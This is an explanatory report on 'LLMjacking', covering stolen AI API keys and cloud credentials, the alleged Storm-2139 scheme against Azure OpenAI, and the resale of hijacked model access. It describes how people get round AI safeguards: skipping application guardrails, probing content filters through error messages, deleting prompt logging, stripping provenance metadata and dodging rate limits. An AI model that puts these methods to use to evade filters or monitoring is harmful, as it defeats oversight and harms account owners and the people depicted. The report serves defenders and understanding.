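# Security of AI model API access: stolen credentials and bypassed application guardrails

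## How a request reaches a model and where it is checked

Most companies that build products on large AI models rent access to them from a provider such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The provider runs the model on its own machines and accepts requests at a network address, called the endpoint, through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how programs communicate. Each request carries a credential, often a secret string that the provider issued to the customer, and the provider bills that customer for every request made with it. Many customers also add safety checks, usually in their own software, which sits between the user and the model. Someone who obtains the credential does not need to go through that software to reach the model.

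LLMjacking is security researchers' term for using someone else's paid access to a large language model (LLM) without permission. Brucato (2024) introduced the word in *LLMjacking*, a May 2024 post on the blog of the cloud-security company Sysdig, to describe an intrusion in which attackers stole cloud credentials to reach hosted models. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* later credited the company's research team with coining the term and defined it broadly, as an attacker obtaining access to an LLM illegally.

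Some people steal access to a model to make money, and others do it to produce forbidden content. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, alleges that a group used stolen customer keys to make thousands of harmful images. Which checks apply to someone with a stolen key depends on where each check sits on the request's path to the model. That path is easiest to see by following a legitimate request.

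### One question to a shop's chatbot

An online shop runs a customer-support chatbot, and a customer asks it why a parcel is late.

| Stage | Who runs it | Credential on arrival | Checks at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The customer | None | None that the shop can rely on |
| Application server | The shop | The customer's session token | Login, limits per customer, application guardrails |
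| AI gateway (optional) | The shop or a vendor | A key that works only at the gateway | Budget, permitted models, sometimes a filter |
| Endpoint | The provider | The shop's API key or cloud token | Validity of the credential, quota, provider-side filter |
| Model | The provider | None of its own | Model refusal |

The browser runs on the customer's machine, where the user can read or change any code the shop sends. Checks in the web page therefore offer little protection, and the shop's key for the model should never be in the browser. The browser does hold a session token, a temporary string that the shop's server issues at login and the browser sends back with each request, so the customer doesn't have to retype a password. The token gives access to the customer's account at the shop and is never sent to the model's provider.

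The application server looks up the order, may run the message through an input filter, and wraps it in a longer text that the customer does not see. The main part of that text is the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, such as to discuss only orders and returns. The server then attaches the shop's credential and sends the request.

A company with many applications may put an AI gateway between them and the model providers. The gateway is software that stores the company's provider keys and routes requests to several models. An application sends a key that works only at the gateway, which replaces it with the provider's key before forwarding the request. Fewer programs then hold provider keys, but the gateway holds all of the company's provider keys.

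At the endpoint, the provider's software checks the credential and the account's quota, filters the prompt, and passes it to the model. The answer goes back through the filter and then to the shop's server, which can inspect it again before the customer reads it, for example to catch an offer of a refund that the shop never gives. The provider is whoever hosts the model, which may not be the company that made it. In Azure OpenAI Service, the source of most of the detail below, Microsoft hosts models that OpenAI trained.

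The request contains very little information about the customer or the chatbot. Microsoft's reference documentation for the service lists an optional field for an identifier of the end user, which can help to detect abuse, but whoever writes the request decides what goes in it. The system prompt reaches the provider as text, and a request with a different system prompt, or with none, is just as valid.

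### What a credential proves

Azure accepts two kinds of credential for these requests. One is an API key, a fixed secret that the program sends with each request and that usually works until someone revokes it. According to Microsoft's complaint, an Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. The other is a token that a program or person gets by signing in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service.

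Both are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any possessor can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In a stricter scheme, the caller would sign data with a private key that never leaves its own machine, and a copied token would be useless without that key. An API key is not formally one of the tokens the standard describes, but anyone who copies it can use it in the same way.

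When the endpoint accepts the shop's key, the provider knows only that the sender has a copy of it. The sender might be the chatbot, a former contractor, or a stranger who found the key in published code, and the provider bills the shop in each case. The key's fifty-two random characters make it practically impossible to guess, but they don't stop someone who has copied it from using it.

A stolen Entra token works for a thief too, but only until it expires. Jones and Hardt point out that access tokens can be short-lived. The one in their example lasts 3,600 seconds, so a thief could use it for an hour at most, while a stolen API key might work for months. This is presumably a large part of why Microsoft's interface documentation recommends tokens as the more secure choice. Yet the complaint describes keys as the default for most Azure services. It also quotes Microsoft's advice to move production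 systems to Entra ID, or else to monitor who has the keys and replace them regularly. One of the quoted warnings mentions "your search service" and seems to come from guidance for a different product.

A cloud identity, which is broader than an API key, is a user, role or service account at a cloud provider, with permissions that may include calling models. A program acts under that identity by presenting a key or token for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reporting on Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), lists what thieves have used: model API keys, cloud access credentials, service account keys, active session tokens, and personal access tokens for GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

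Unlike the credentials above, Amazon's long-lived access keys include a secret that the program uses to sign each request but does not send, so someone who reads the traffic gets nothing reusable. This protects the secret only in transit. A thief who copies it from a server can sign requests as well as the owner can, so stealing it has the same effect as stealing a bearer credential.

### Sending prompts and changing settings

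What an attacker can do with a stolen credential depends on which of two interfaces accepts it. The inference interface takes prompts and returns answers. The administrative interface creates and changes the accounts, keys, filter settings, and deployments that the inference interface depends on. A deployment is a named copy of a model that a customer has set up for use.

Microsoft calls the administrative side, where customers create resources and deploy models, the control plane, and the rest the data plane. The complaint divides the data plane into inference and "authoring", which covers jobs such as uploading files and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples). API keys belong to the data plane. Customers view and manage them in the Azure portal, a web console they sign in to with a cloud identity.

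A thief with the shop's API key can run prompts through the shop's existing deployments, but the key alone does not let him create a new deployment or write a looser filter policy. A thief with a cloud identity might be able to do both, and also read out the API keys for later use, depending on the identity's permissions. Companies often grant more permissions than a job needs.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that in several cases Google's researchers investigated, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders used stolen credentials to switch them on. A company can therefore suffer this theft without using AI models at all. Sysdig noted in 2024 that the big cloud providers required customers to request access to a model before running it, but usually granted it quickly, and that nobody should count this step as a security mechanism.

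### Three kinds of safety check

Application guardrails are safety checks in the customer's own software, such as the shop's system prompt, list of permitted topics and input filter. They are the only checks designed for the shop's particular business, because only the shop knows that its chatbot has no reason to discuss medicine or write code.

Microsoft relies on customers to build safeguards into their applications. Its code of conduct, as quoted in the complaint, requires them to include "strong technical limits on inputs and outputs" to reduce misuse beyond the application's purpose, and to take measures against fraudulent users. This is a reasonable division of labour, but someone who calls the endpoint directly hasn't agreed to the code and bypasses the limits in the customer's application.

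A provider-side filter is a check that the host runs on requests and responses at the endpoint. Azure's filter runs alongside the model as a set of separate classifiers, programs trained to sort content into categories. They look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, the default for the GPT text models blocks medium and high severity content in both prompts and responses, but allows low severity content. The default for the image generator DALL·E blocks low severity content too. When text is streamed, the service normally holds each portion back until the filter has run. Customers can choose an asynchronous mode that returns text immediately, so a warning may come after the user has read the flagged text.

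The default safety policies cover all models except audio models such as Whisper. On one page, Microsoft describes all the safety policies as configurable, but on another it lets only approved customers turn filters off. Together, the pages suggest that ordinary customers can adjust the filters within limits and approved customers can remove them. The settings belong to the customer's resource, and the customer attaches them to deployments.

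Microsoft runs a slower process behind the filter, called abuse monitoring. The service stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, software looks for recurring patterns of harmful use, and authorised employees may review what it flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and may eventually suspend access. Monitoring does not stop the first bad request, but the email could be how the shop learns of a theft. Microsoft also lets some customers with sensitive data turn monitoring off, and Azure then stores none of their prompts.

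Model refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. It is part of how the model responds, not a separate program, so it is present on every route to the model. Makers can also limit a model by leaving material out of its training data. According to the complaint, OpenAI says that it removed the most explicit images from DALL·E's training data. Such a gap also remains wherever the model runs. Neither measure is a guarantee, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

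### A direct call with the shop's key

Someone who calls the endpoint with the shop's stolen key skips every application guardrail. The provider-side filter and the model's refusals still apply, unless the shop's account settings weaken them.

The first example is a harmless request for a program that sorts tax records. The shop's chatbot should decline it, because the system prompt confines the model to orders and returns. If a thief sends the same request straight to the endpoint, the model writes the program, since the request contains nothing harmful for the filter to catch or the model to refuse. The shop's limit on topics exists only as text in the system prompt, which the thief did not send. Someone who only wants expensive model time at another's expense therefore does not need to defeat the filter or the model's refusals.

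If a request for graphic violence comes through the chat window, the shop's input filter might stop it, and Azure's filter should stop it if the shop's does not. If the thief sends the request directly, it skips the shop's filter but still passes through Azure's, at whatever threshold the shop chose. A stolen key would be more useful to this thief if it belonged to a company that reviews violent footage and had Microsoft's approval to run without content filters, because the exemption applies to the customer's deployment and would cover the thief's requests too.

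The direct caller also bypasses controls that are not usually thought of as safety checks. The shop may limit each customer to twenty questions a day, but the endpoint enforces only the quota for the whole account. The chatbot's logs don't record the direct calls, which appear only in the provider's records and on the bill. If the application uses a gateway, a thief with a key issued by the gateway is still subject to its budget and filters, while a thief with the provider's key can bypass them.

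Calling a model directly with stolen credentials is different from jailbreaking it, although news reports sometimes confuse the two. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a filter misses it, or so that the model answers something its training should have made it decline. A direct call never passes through the application guardrails, so the prompt needs no special wording to get past them. Google's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, make the same distinction. They describe people who manipulate customer-support chatbots into unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, as low-level resource thieves, whereas LLMjackers "bypass these front-end interfaces to target backend model resources directly".

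The right fix depends on whether the misuse goes through the application or uses a stolen key to call the model directly. A shop whose chatbot keeps writing code for strangers can tighten the system prompt or add a filter. Neither change stops someone with a stolen key, so the shop has to revoke the key or rely on checks at the endpoint.

The same person can use stolen credentials and also bypass guardrails. Microsoft alleges that the defendants in its lawsuit used stolen customer keys to get access, then used software designed to get around its content filters. If so, the keys let them bypass any guardrails the customers had built, but they still had to get around Microsoft's own filters.

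## Storm-2139: stolen Azure OpenAI keys used to make prohibited images

Microsoft alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 used stolen Azure OpenAI keys to make sexual images of celebrities and sold the same access to others. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, and named four people in an amended complaint of 27 February 2025. Almost everything public about the case comes from that complaint and Microsoft's own articles, and nothing published shows that a court has tested Microsoft's allegations.

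### Discovery in July 2024

According to a Microsoft feature article from May 2025, Phillip Misner, who heads the company's AI Incident Detection and Response team, learned on a Friday afternoon in July that someone had stolen a customer's key for an image generator and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key. More stolen keys then turned up on an anonymous message board known for hateful material, and Microsoft began a company-wide response. The Friday was probably 26 July 2024, the first date on which Microsoft alleges fraudulent traffic in its complaint.

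Revoking the first key stopped only whoever was using it. According to the complaint, the group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them from at least July to September 2024. Microsoft alleges that the misuse would have continued after September if it had not invalidated and replaced the affected customers' credentials.

Another paragraph of the complaint alleges that the defendants continued their scheme until at least January 2025, with the placeholder "DATE" presumably left where the day should be. Both statements could be true if the group kept its infrastructure running, or switched to other companies' models, after it lost the Azure keys, but the complaint does not include an explanation.

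### Where the keys came from

Microsoft says the keys were publicly accessible. Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brought the suit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* in January 2025 that the group exploited credentials "scraped from public websites". *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, which accompanied the amended complaint, says "public sources" instead, and the May feature says that customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform. None of the three articles names the site.

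Microsoft is more guarded in the complaint, where it says that exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys is unknown, but alleges a pattern of systematic theft. It explains that programmers sometimes leave keys in source code they publish, and thieves use software to search public code for them. Thieves also break into private systems to steal keys. In a footnote, Microsoft adds that at least one defendant has been active on a known site for trading data from breaches.

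The accounts are compatible if Microsoft traced some of the keys to public pages and could not trace the rest. Masada's article came out seven weeks before the more cautious complaint, so new evidence doesn't explain the difference. The complaint is probably more reliable, because Microsoft's lawyers have to defend its wording in court.

Keeping keys off public pages was enough to protect other customers from this group if it got every key from such pages, but not if some keys came from breaches.

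### The client program and the reverse proxy

Microsoft alleges that the group built two pieces of software. The first was a client program that ran on the user's computer. The group adapted an open-source package into a simple form where the user typed a description of a picture. The program turned the description into a request to the image generator DALL·E and disguised it as a request from a legitimate customer. In Microsoft's account, the form let less skilled people exploit stolen keys without writing any code. The group offered the program as a download from a public page, so it did not need to host the program on a website.

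The second piece was a reverse proxy, a server that takes users' requests and forwards them to another service under its own credentials. It stood between the client program and Azure. According to the complaint, a request took this course:

1. The client program sent the user's request to the proxy.
2. The proxy forwarded it to one of a list of Azure endpoints belonging to customers, through a tunnel operated by the network company Cloudflare.
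3. If Azure produced an image, the proxy fetched it and saved a copy on a computer at an Amazon cloud address in Virginia.
4. The proxy logged the prompt and sent the result back to the user. If Azure had refused, the proxy logged what the filter had reported.

To call a model on Azure, a user needs a key, the endpoint of the customer it belongs to, and the name of a deployment there. Microsoft alleges that the defendants had all three. A proxy can supply the endpoint and deployment name, so users don't need to know them. It can also make access easier to sell. If the operator adds the keys at the proxy, buyers never see them, and the operator can replace a revoked key without telling anyone. These reasons for building a proxy are an inference, because the complaint doesn't make clear whether the client program or the proxy added the keys. In the feature, Microsoft says only that the proxy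 hid the activity.

Microsoft's February article divides the group into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who modified and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often sold several levels of service at different prices. The complaint has only two groups, infrastructure providers and end users. The article also uses its own labels loosely. It introduces the four named people as the primary developers, but its chart shows three of them as providers.

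The four appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the man in Hong Kong adapted the proxy to Google's cloud and had what appear to be stolen Google credentials. The men in the United Kingdom and Vietnam allegedly had versions that could access several companies' models. If so, replacing every stolen Azure key would have left part of the business intact. Microsoft also links an Illinois resident to the proxy software. It dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complications with a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again.

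Seven of the people in the complaint are users, four of whom allegedly made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The other three do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and presumably only wanted to generate images for free.

The number of additional users is uncertain. Microsoft reproduces an email in which the sender told its lawyers about a proxy with more than 3,500 users and thefts from Azure that might run to millions. The sender was trying to incriminate other people, and Microsoft does not confirm either figure.

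### Which controls failed

Azure's authentication accepted the requests because the stolen keys were valid. Using a stolen key also bypassed Microsoft's customer screening. Microsoft describes the Azure OpenAI Service as a limited-access service, open only to customers who meet its eligibility criteria, but someone with a stolen key used the service under the owner's approval.

Requests went from the client program to the proxy and then directly to Azure, without passing through the customers' own applications. The complaint doesn't describe what guardrails the customers had built, but any guardrails in those applications would not have applied to these requests.

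Azure's content filter still received the requests, because it runs at the endpoint. So did a second safeguard, prompt transformation, which by default rewrites every description before DALL·E generates the image. Microsoft uses it to make results safer in areas such as depictions of public figures and deceptive images of political candidates, so the image may differ from what the user described. OpenAI says it also took steps to stop DALL·E from producing photorealistic faces of real people. If users still made intimate images of celebrities, as Microsoft alleges, some of their requests got past all of these safeguards.

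According to the complaint, the client program tried to keep Azure from rewriting prompts and reported when Azure had rejected one, which helped users learn what the filter blocked.

When the filter stops a request, Azure returns an error that identifies the filter as the cause. Developers need this to tell a blocked prompt from a broken program, but someone trying to get past the filter can use the same error to find roughly where its limits lie. One rejection reveals very little, but Microsoft says the users entered thousands of malicious prompts, kept revising the blocked ones and shared what worked.

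Stolen keys probably made it less risky to learn by testing the filter. A paying customer who keeps testing it risks suspension under Microsoft's abuse monitoring, while a user of Storm-2139's proxy risked somebody else's account and could switch to another key if Microsoft closed that account. Microsoft does not make this argument in the complaint, but it follows from how the monitoring works.

A provider could return a vaguer error, which would slow down people who probe the filter but also make work harder for honest developers. Microsoft says in the feature that it closed the particular workarounds it had found and strengthened its safeguards, but it does not report making its errors vaguer.

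Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images but does not disclose how many requests the filter blocked, so it is impossible to say how well the filter performed overall. It could have blocked nearly all of a very large number of attempts, or it could have missed most of them.

Microsoft also writes in both of its early articles that the group altered the capabilities of the AI services. This presumably refers to the workarounds rather than to switching off a customer's filters. An API key does not allow someone to do that, and the complaint describes no change to any customer's filter settings.

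### Removal of provenance metadata

Filters can't affect an image once it exists, so Azure attaches a record called Content Credentials to the images it makes to help people trace them. The record is stored in the file's metadata and follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that Microsoft helped found. It identifies the Azure OpenAI Service as the tool that produced the image, but doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt.

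Microsoft alleges that images arrived on the computer in Virginia with this record intact, but that the group's system could also replace it with the tool's own metadata. Microsoft doesn't say in the complaint how often anyone used this function.

Microsoft also does not say how much the removal of Content Credentials hindered its investigators. The closest evidence is in the May feature, where Microsoft says Content Credentials helped establish the origin of many of the images that investigators found. For an image without the record, they would have needed some other link to Azure. They could have compared it with the outputs that Azure stores for abuse monitoring, but Azure keeps those for at most 30 days, which would have been too short for an image that surfaced two months after its creation. They might also have used the copies on the Virginia computer, once they could access them.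 Stripping the record therefore probably made some images slower or impossible to trace.

The replacement metadata may have helped a little by tying an image to the group's tool, but it did not show which customer's key the image was billed to. Removing the original metadata also deprives the person pictured of quick evidence that the image is synthetic.

### The legal claims

The amended complaint contains seven claims. The last two rest on Virginia law and the others on federal statutes.

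| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered protected computers without authorisation and caused losses above the statute's threshold of $5,000 |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | They got around technical measures that control access to copyrighted software |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | They supplied other people with technology designed for that purpose |
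| Lanham Act (trademark) | They made or spread harmful images with the Microsoft mark in the metadata |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | They formed an enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen access credentials |
| Trespass to chattels | They burdened Microsoft's computers and cost it time and money |
| Tortious interference | They knowingly drained the funds of customers who had contracts with Microsoft |

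The computer-fraud claim is the most straightforward because it depends on access, not on a prohibited image. Microsoft therefore brings it against the three users who made nothing against the rules, but leaves them out of the trademark and racketeering claims. Microsoft ties the Hong Kong man's version of the proxy to Google's cloud and does not accuse him of entering Microsoft's own computers, but it does accuse him of trafficking in circumvention tools and of racketeering.

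The copyright claims rely on a federal law against circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Nobody accuses the group of copying Microsoft's software. Microsoft argues that the programs behind the Azure OpenAI Service, including those that carry out its filtering policies, are copyrighted works, and that API keys, endpoint details and deployment identifiers control access to them. Under this theory, someone who sends stolen access details to the service has circumvented that control.

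A defendant could object that a valid key, even a stolen one, grants access as designed, so using it circumvents nothing. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants used technical means to bypass the content filters and reach parts of the software that would otherwise have been closed to them. This argument treats a safety filter as an access control on a copyrighted work. If a court accepted it, the same reasoning might apply to a paying customer who bypasses a filter, which would change the law much more than a ruling limited to stolen keys.

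Microsoft asks for statutory damages as an alternative to proving its actual losses. These damages range from $200 to $2,500 per act, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each of the two copyright claims. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. Microsoft does not estimate its total loss in the complaint, but says that staff and outside lawyers spent months on the matter and that the stolen services were worth more than $5,000.

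The trademark claim seems to conflict with the allegation about metadata, because it depends on images that still carried Microsoft's mark, while the group's system could remove the mark. Both can be true of different copies. A harder problem for Microsoft is that the metadata was accurate, since its service had made the images. Microsoft answers that the mark would mislead people into thinking the company was affiliated with the defendants.

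The racketeering claim mainly targets the people who ran the infrastructure and sold access to it, and would allow Microsoft to collect three times its damages. The claim requires a pattern of crimes, which is one reason Microsoft's complaint about Azure includes the alleged theft of Google credentials.

Most of the people in the complaint seem to live outside the United States, so Microsoft also had to connect them with Virginia. The company cites the computer where the proxy saved images, and two organisations in Reston, Virginia, that manage internet addresses ending in .org and .net, since the group used one of each.

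### The seizure, the reaction and the missing outcome

Microsoft filed its original complaint under seal, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin. Secrecy presumably kept the group from moving its equipment before Microsoft could act. *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a case page from the legal news service Law360, gives the filing date as 19 December 2024 and the judge as Michael Nachmanoff. He authorised Microsoft to seize a website, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025.

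The site was a node in the proxy network, so seizing it interrupted the service. Masada said the seizure was also meant to gather evidence about the people behind the tools, find out how they made money and disrupt any other infrastructure that was discovered.

The group quickly noticed the seizure. Kowatek's *Microsoft Sues Hacking Group Exploiting Azure AI for Harmful Content Creation*, a repost of a report by The Hacker News, describes an allegation that members responded by trying to delete web pages, the client program's code repository and parts of the proxy. In channels Microsoft was monitoring, people speculated about the unnamed defendants' identities. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to those lawyers to blame one another, and Microsoft says such tips helped it name defendants in February. People who accuse their associates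 have an obvious reason to distort the truth, so the tips are more useful as leads than as proof.

Microsoft presents this reaction as a sign of a powerful deterrent effect. It does show that the suit frightened people inside the group, but not whether it discouraged anyone else. In its complaint, Microsoft predicts that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more stolen credentials. Three days after the unsealing, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, "Not sure this will ..."

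According to Microsoft's dates, replacing the stolen keys ended the misuse of those customers' accounts about three months before the company sued. The lawsuit allowed Microsoft to seize the website and identify people behind the scheme.

No published source reports whether or how the case, number 1:24-cv-02323, ended. Law360's page lists no judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's operations with entries up to June 2026, describes the seizure under the group's other name, FizzDogg, and mentions neither a judgment nor an arrest. The list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have reported similar results in this one. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was referring people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere, but no resulting charges are publicly known. The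 court's docket could still contain a ruling that received no coverage.

The case might end in a default judgment, which a court enters when the defendants do not respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants it had sued in 2019. Judging by the court and the date, this seems to be Microsoft's case against a hacking group linked to North Korea. If the people Microsoft links to Storm-2139 also do not respond, the company could win without anyone challenging its account of the keys, the proxy or the images.

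## Hijacked cloud accounts and the resale of model access

The keys in the Storm-2139 case gave access to models that the victims had already set up. Other thieves target cloud identities, which may also let them switch on models that the victim never used, create new keys and change other accounts' permissions. Sysdig, Google and the security company CrowdStrike have investigated such intrusions, and Google traced some of the stolen access to services that resell it by subscription.

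### What a cloud identity adds to a model key

A stolen model key can do a lot of damage by itself. According to TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, a development team in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, until a thief ran up about $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. The developers deleted the exposed keys and disabled Gemini access, which should end this kind of theft because a model key can't be used to create another key.

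An intruder with a stolen cloud identity can create extra API keys and accounts that still work if the victim revokes only the credential stolen first. Google published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, its incident-response business. It describes a group, which Google labels UNC6993, that broke in through a misconfigured service account key and used it to reach an AI service. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, Google says the group then tried to create more API keys and enable more services in its victims' cloud projects. Other intruders created backdoor accounts, and Help Net Security reports that one disguised its account as an internal tool for optimising bills.

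Mandiant investigated another intruder who did more than run prompts. According to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article on an earlier Google report from 8 September 2026, the intruder found a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed and used it to get into the company's Google Cloud account. The intruder then switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, created a service account with permission to edit resources, and exported its key. The intruder also searched the company's data tables for more credentials, applied for a higher quota of graphics processors, and ran several large machines at the company's expense. A model key would not have allowed any of these steps. Some of the processing used the company's data, so the company may have lost confidential information as well as money.

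A refusal from the cloud provider may not stop an intruder for long. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an intruder tried to run models with a long-term access key for a company's cloud identity. The cloud service returned errors, including one showing that nobody had completed a required form about the intended use of the models. The intruder then used the key to create temporary credentials, attached an administrator policy to them, and named the session to look like an ordinary login. CrowdStrike thinks the intruder used this session to sign in to the provider's web console and submit the form. After that, requests to the models succeeded.

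CrowdStrike writes that the intruder had gained elevated access, but also that the new credentials carried the same permissions as the compromised user. If the second, more specific statement is right, the temporary session mainly provided a way into the web console, and the stolen identity already had the permissions the intruder needed. In that case, the company's mistake was giving very broad permissions to an identity with a long-term key. The provider's form could not make up for that, since it covered the intended use of the models but did not establish who was requesting access.

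Thieves have been trying to activate models in hijacked accounts since at least 2024. In May of that year, Sysdig's first report described intruders who used models already available in the accounts they entered. By September, Sysdig had seen others try to activate models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. All the form submissions that Sysdig logged produced errors, but the intruder in CrowdStrike's case apparently completed the form.

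A cloud identity may also give a thief control over the victim's records. Bedrock customers can choose to log the text of prompts and answers. The first thieves Sysdig studied checked this setting, and the proxy software they seem to have used was designed to avoid Amazon keys with logging switched on. Later intruders deleted the logging configuration. Amazon's separate record of account activity still showed which model someone had called, but it didn't contain the prompts.

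### What the thefts cost

| | Sysdig, 2024 | CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Google and Mandiant, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Stolen cloud credentials, in the first case from a server running a vulnerable version of the Laravel web framework | Long-term access key for a cloud identity | Mostly cloud credentials, such as service account keys, GitHub tokens and session tokens |
| Obstacle | Some models not enabled | Use-case form not completed | AI services switched off in several cases |
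| Highest reported volume | 61,000 requests in three hours | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Over 500,000 calls in under eight hours |
| Cost | Estimated maximum of $46,080 a day, later over $100,000 | Not published | Over $100,000 in a day in some cases, totals up to $1 million |

Sysdig's first estimate is a worst-case calculation, not a bill that anyone received. It uses the 2024 prices and quotas for Claude 2, a model from Anthropic:

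(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

The 500,000 is the number of tokens that Bedrock would process per minute. Tokens here are the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text, not access tokens. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, and Sysdig used the average. It assumed that a thief would use the whole quota around the clock in four of Amazon's regions. The total would be $23,040 a day if all the tokens were input and $69,120 if all were output. Sysdig later raised the maximum to more than $100,000 because the newer Claude 3 Opus could cost two to three times as much. It also pointed out that a thief who uses up the quota can keep the victim's own applications from reaching the model.

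By 2026, Google was reporting losses of this size from real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as having observed, across several incidents, fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and cumulative charges of $1 million at some organisations. UNC6993 also ran up more than $100,000, but Google says only that it did so "quickly", not that it did so in a day.

The intruder in CrowdStrike's case was the fastest of the three, sending nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. The provider's rate limit then took effect, and CrowdStrike found few requests in the logs after that. The limit worked even though the credential was valid and the intruder had dealt with the missing form. But a high number of requests doesn't necessarily mean a high bill. Shivam notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gives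 no final bill for the incident. The requests also produced a wide range of errors, and the victim presumably paid nothing for those that failed.

Another intruder in Google's report signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose expensive models, and watched the provider's billing page to see how the charges grew. The intruder got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. Limits on each account do little to stop someone who can create more, which gives attackers another reason to prefer a cloud identity to a model key.

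All three companies sell security products or services and benefit when customers worry about this kind of theft. Their cases are not a random sample, because companies tend to call in Mandiant after a serious incident and CrowdStrike mostly sees its own customers' systems. Sysdig describes logging "in our setup", which suggests it controlled the account where at least some of the activity took place. CrowdStrike mentions "several" financially motivated adversaries and Google "multiple" incidents, so their reports don't show how likely a company is to suffer such a theft.

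Claims about growth need similar care. Sysdig reported a tenfold increase in model requests during July 2024. It had detected just over 85,000 requests over several months, but 61,000 of them came in three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. These two bursts account for almost 90% of the total, and a few thieves could have produced both. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) reports the impression of Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, that Google saw only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now sees a real ecosystem.

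The evidence that these thefts happen and can be very expensive is much stronger than the evidence on how common they are. Three companies with different customers describe similar methods, and the developers in Mexico, who had no security product to sell, reported a loss of the same order of magnitude. According to World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起*, Google's cases also involved several cloud services and model providers, so a weakness at one provider can't explain them all.

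### How stolen access becomes a subscription

Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers". It describes some criminals breaking into companies and collecting credentials, while others run the mixers and deal with the customers. In one investigation, Google found two groups working together this way.

Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* describes how a mixer uses stolen keys to forward subscribers' prompts, while its operators keep the fees and the victims pay for the model. It works like the reverse proxy in the Storm-2139 case, but as a larger business that pools credentials from many victims. The operators measure each subscriber's use and hide where requests come from, partly with the kind of open-source gateway software that legitimate companies use to manage their own keys. Some intruders also attack such gateways. One in Google's report exploited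 a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway to gain administrator credentials.

Sysdig suspected resale as early as May 2024, when it found signs of a proxy that could manage many accounts without showing the credentials to its users. CrowdStrike's 2026 case provides stronger evidence of resale. Most of the requests varied widely in length and went to many models and regions, which is consistent with many unrelated customers. The intruder also sent very short requests, mostly to one large model in one region, probably to check that the service still worked. CrowdStrike discusses the case together with "cost harvesting", in which attackers deliberately run up a bill to hurt the victim, but the traffic looks more like resale, with the bill as a side effect.

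Resellers need a steady supply of credentials because victims keep revoking them. One group in Google's report collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. UNC6993 also ran a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users that tricked visitors into pasting data containing an active access token. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points to malicious software packages that developers download without suspicion. Once installed, the packages steal credentials and infect whatever the developer releases next. Unit 42 thinks that credentials from these campaigns could supply resellers, which it calls "transfer stations", for years, though it seems to assume that victims will leave the credentials valid that long.

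Malware on ordinary computers is another source of stolen access. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the identity-management company Okta, examines data released on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens. A thief who copies one can use the account without the password or second factor.

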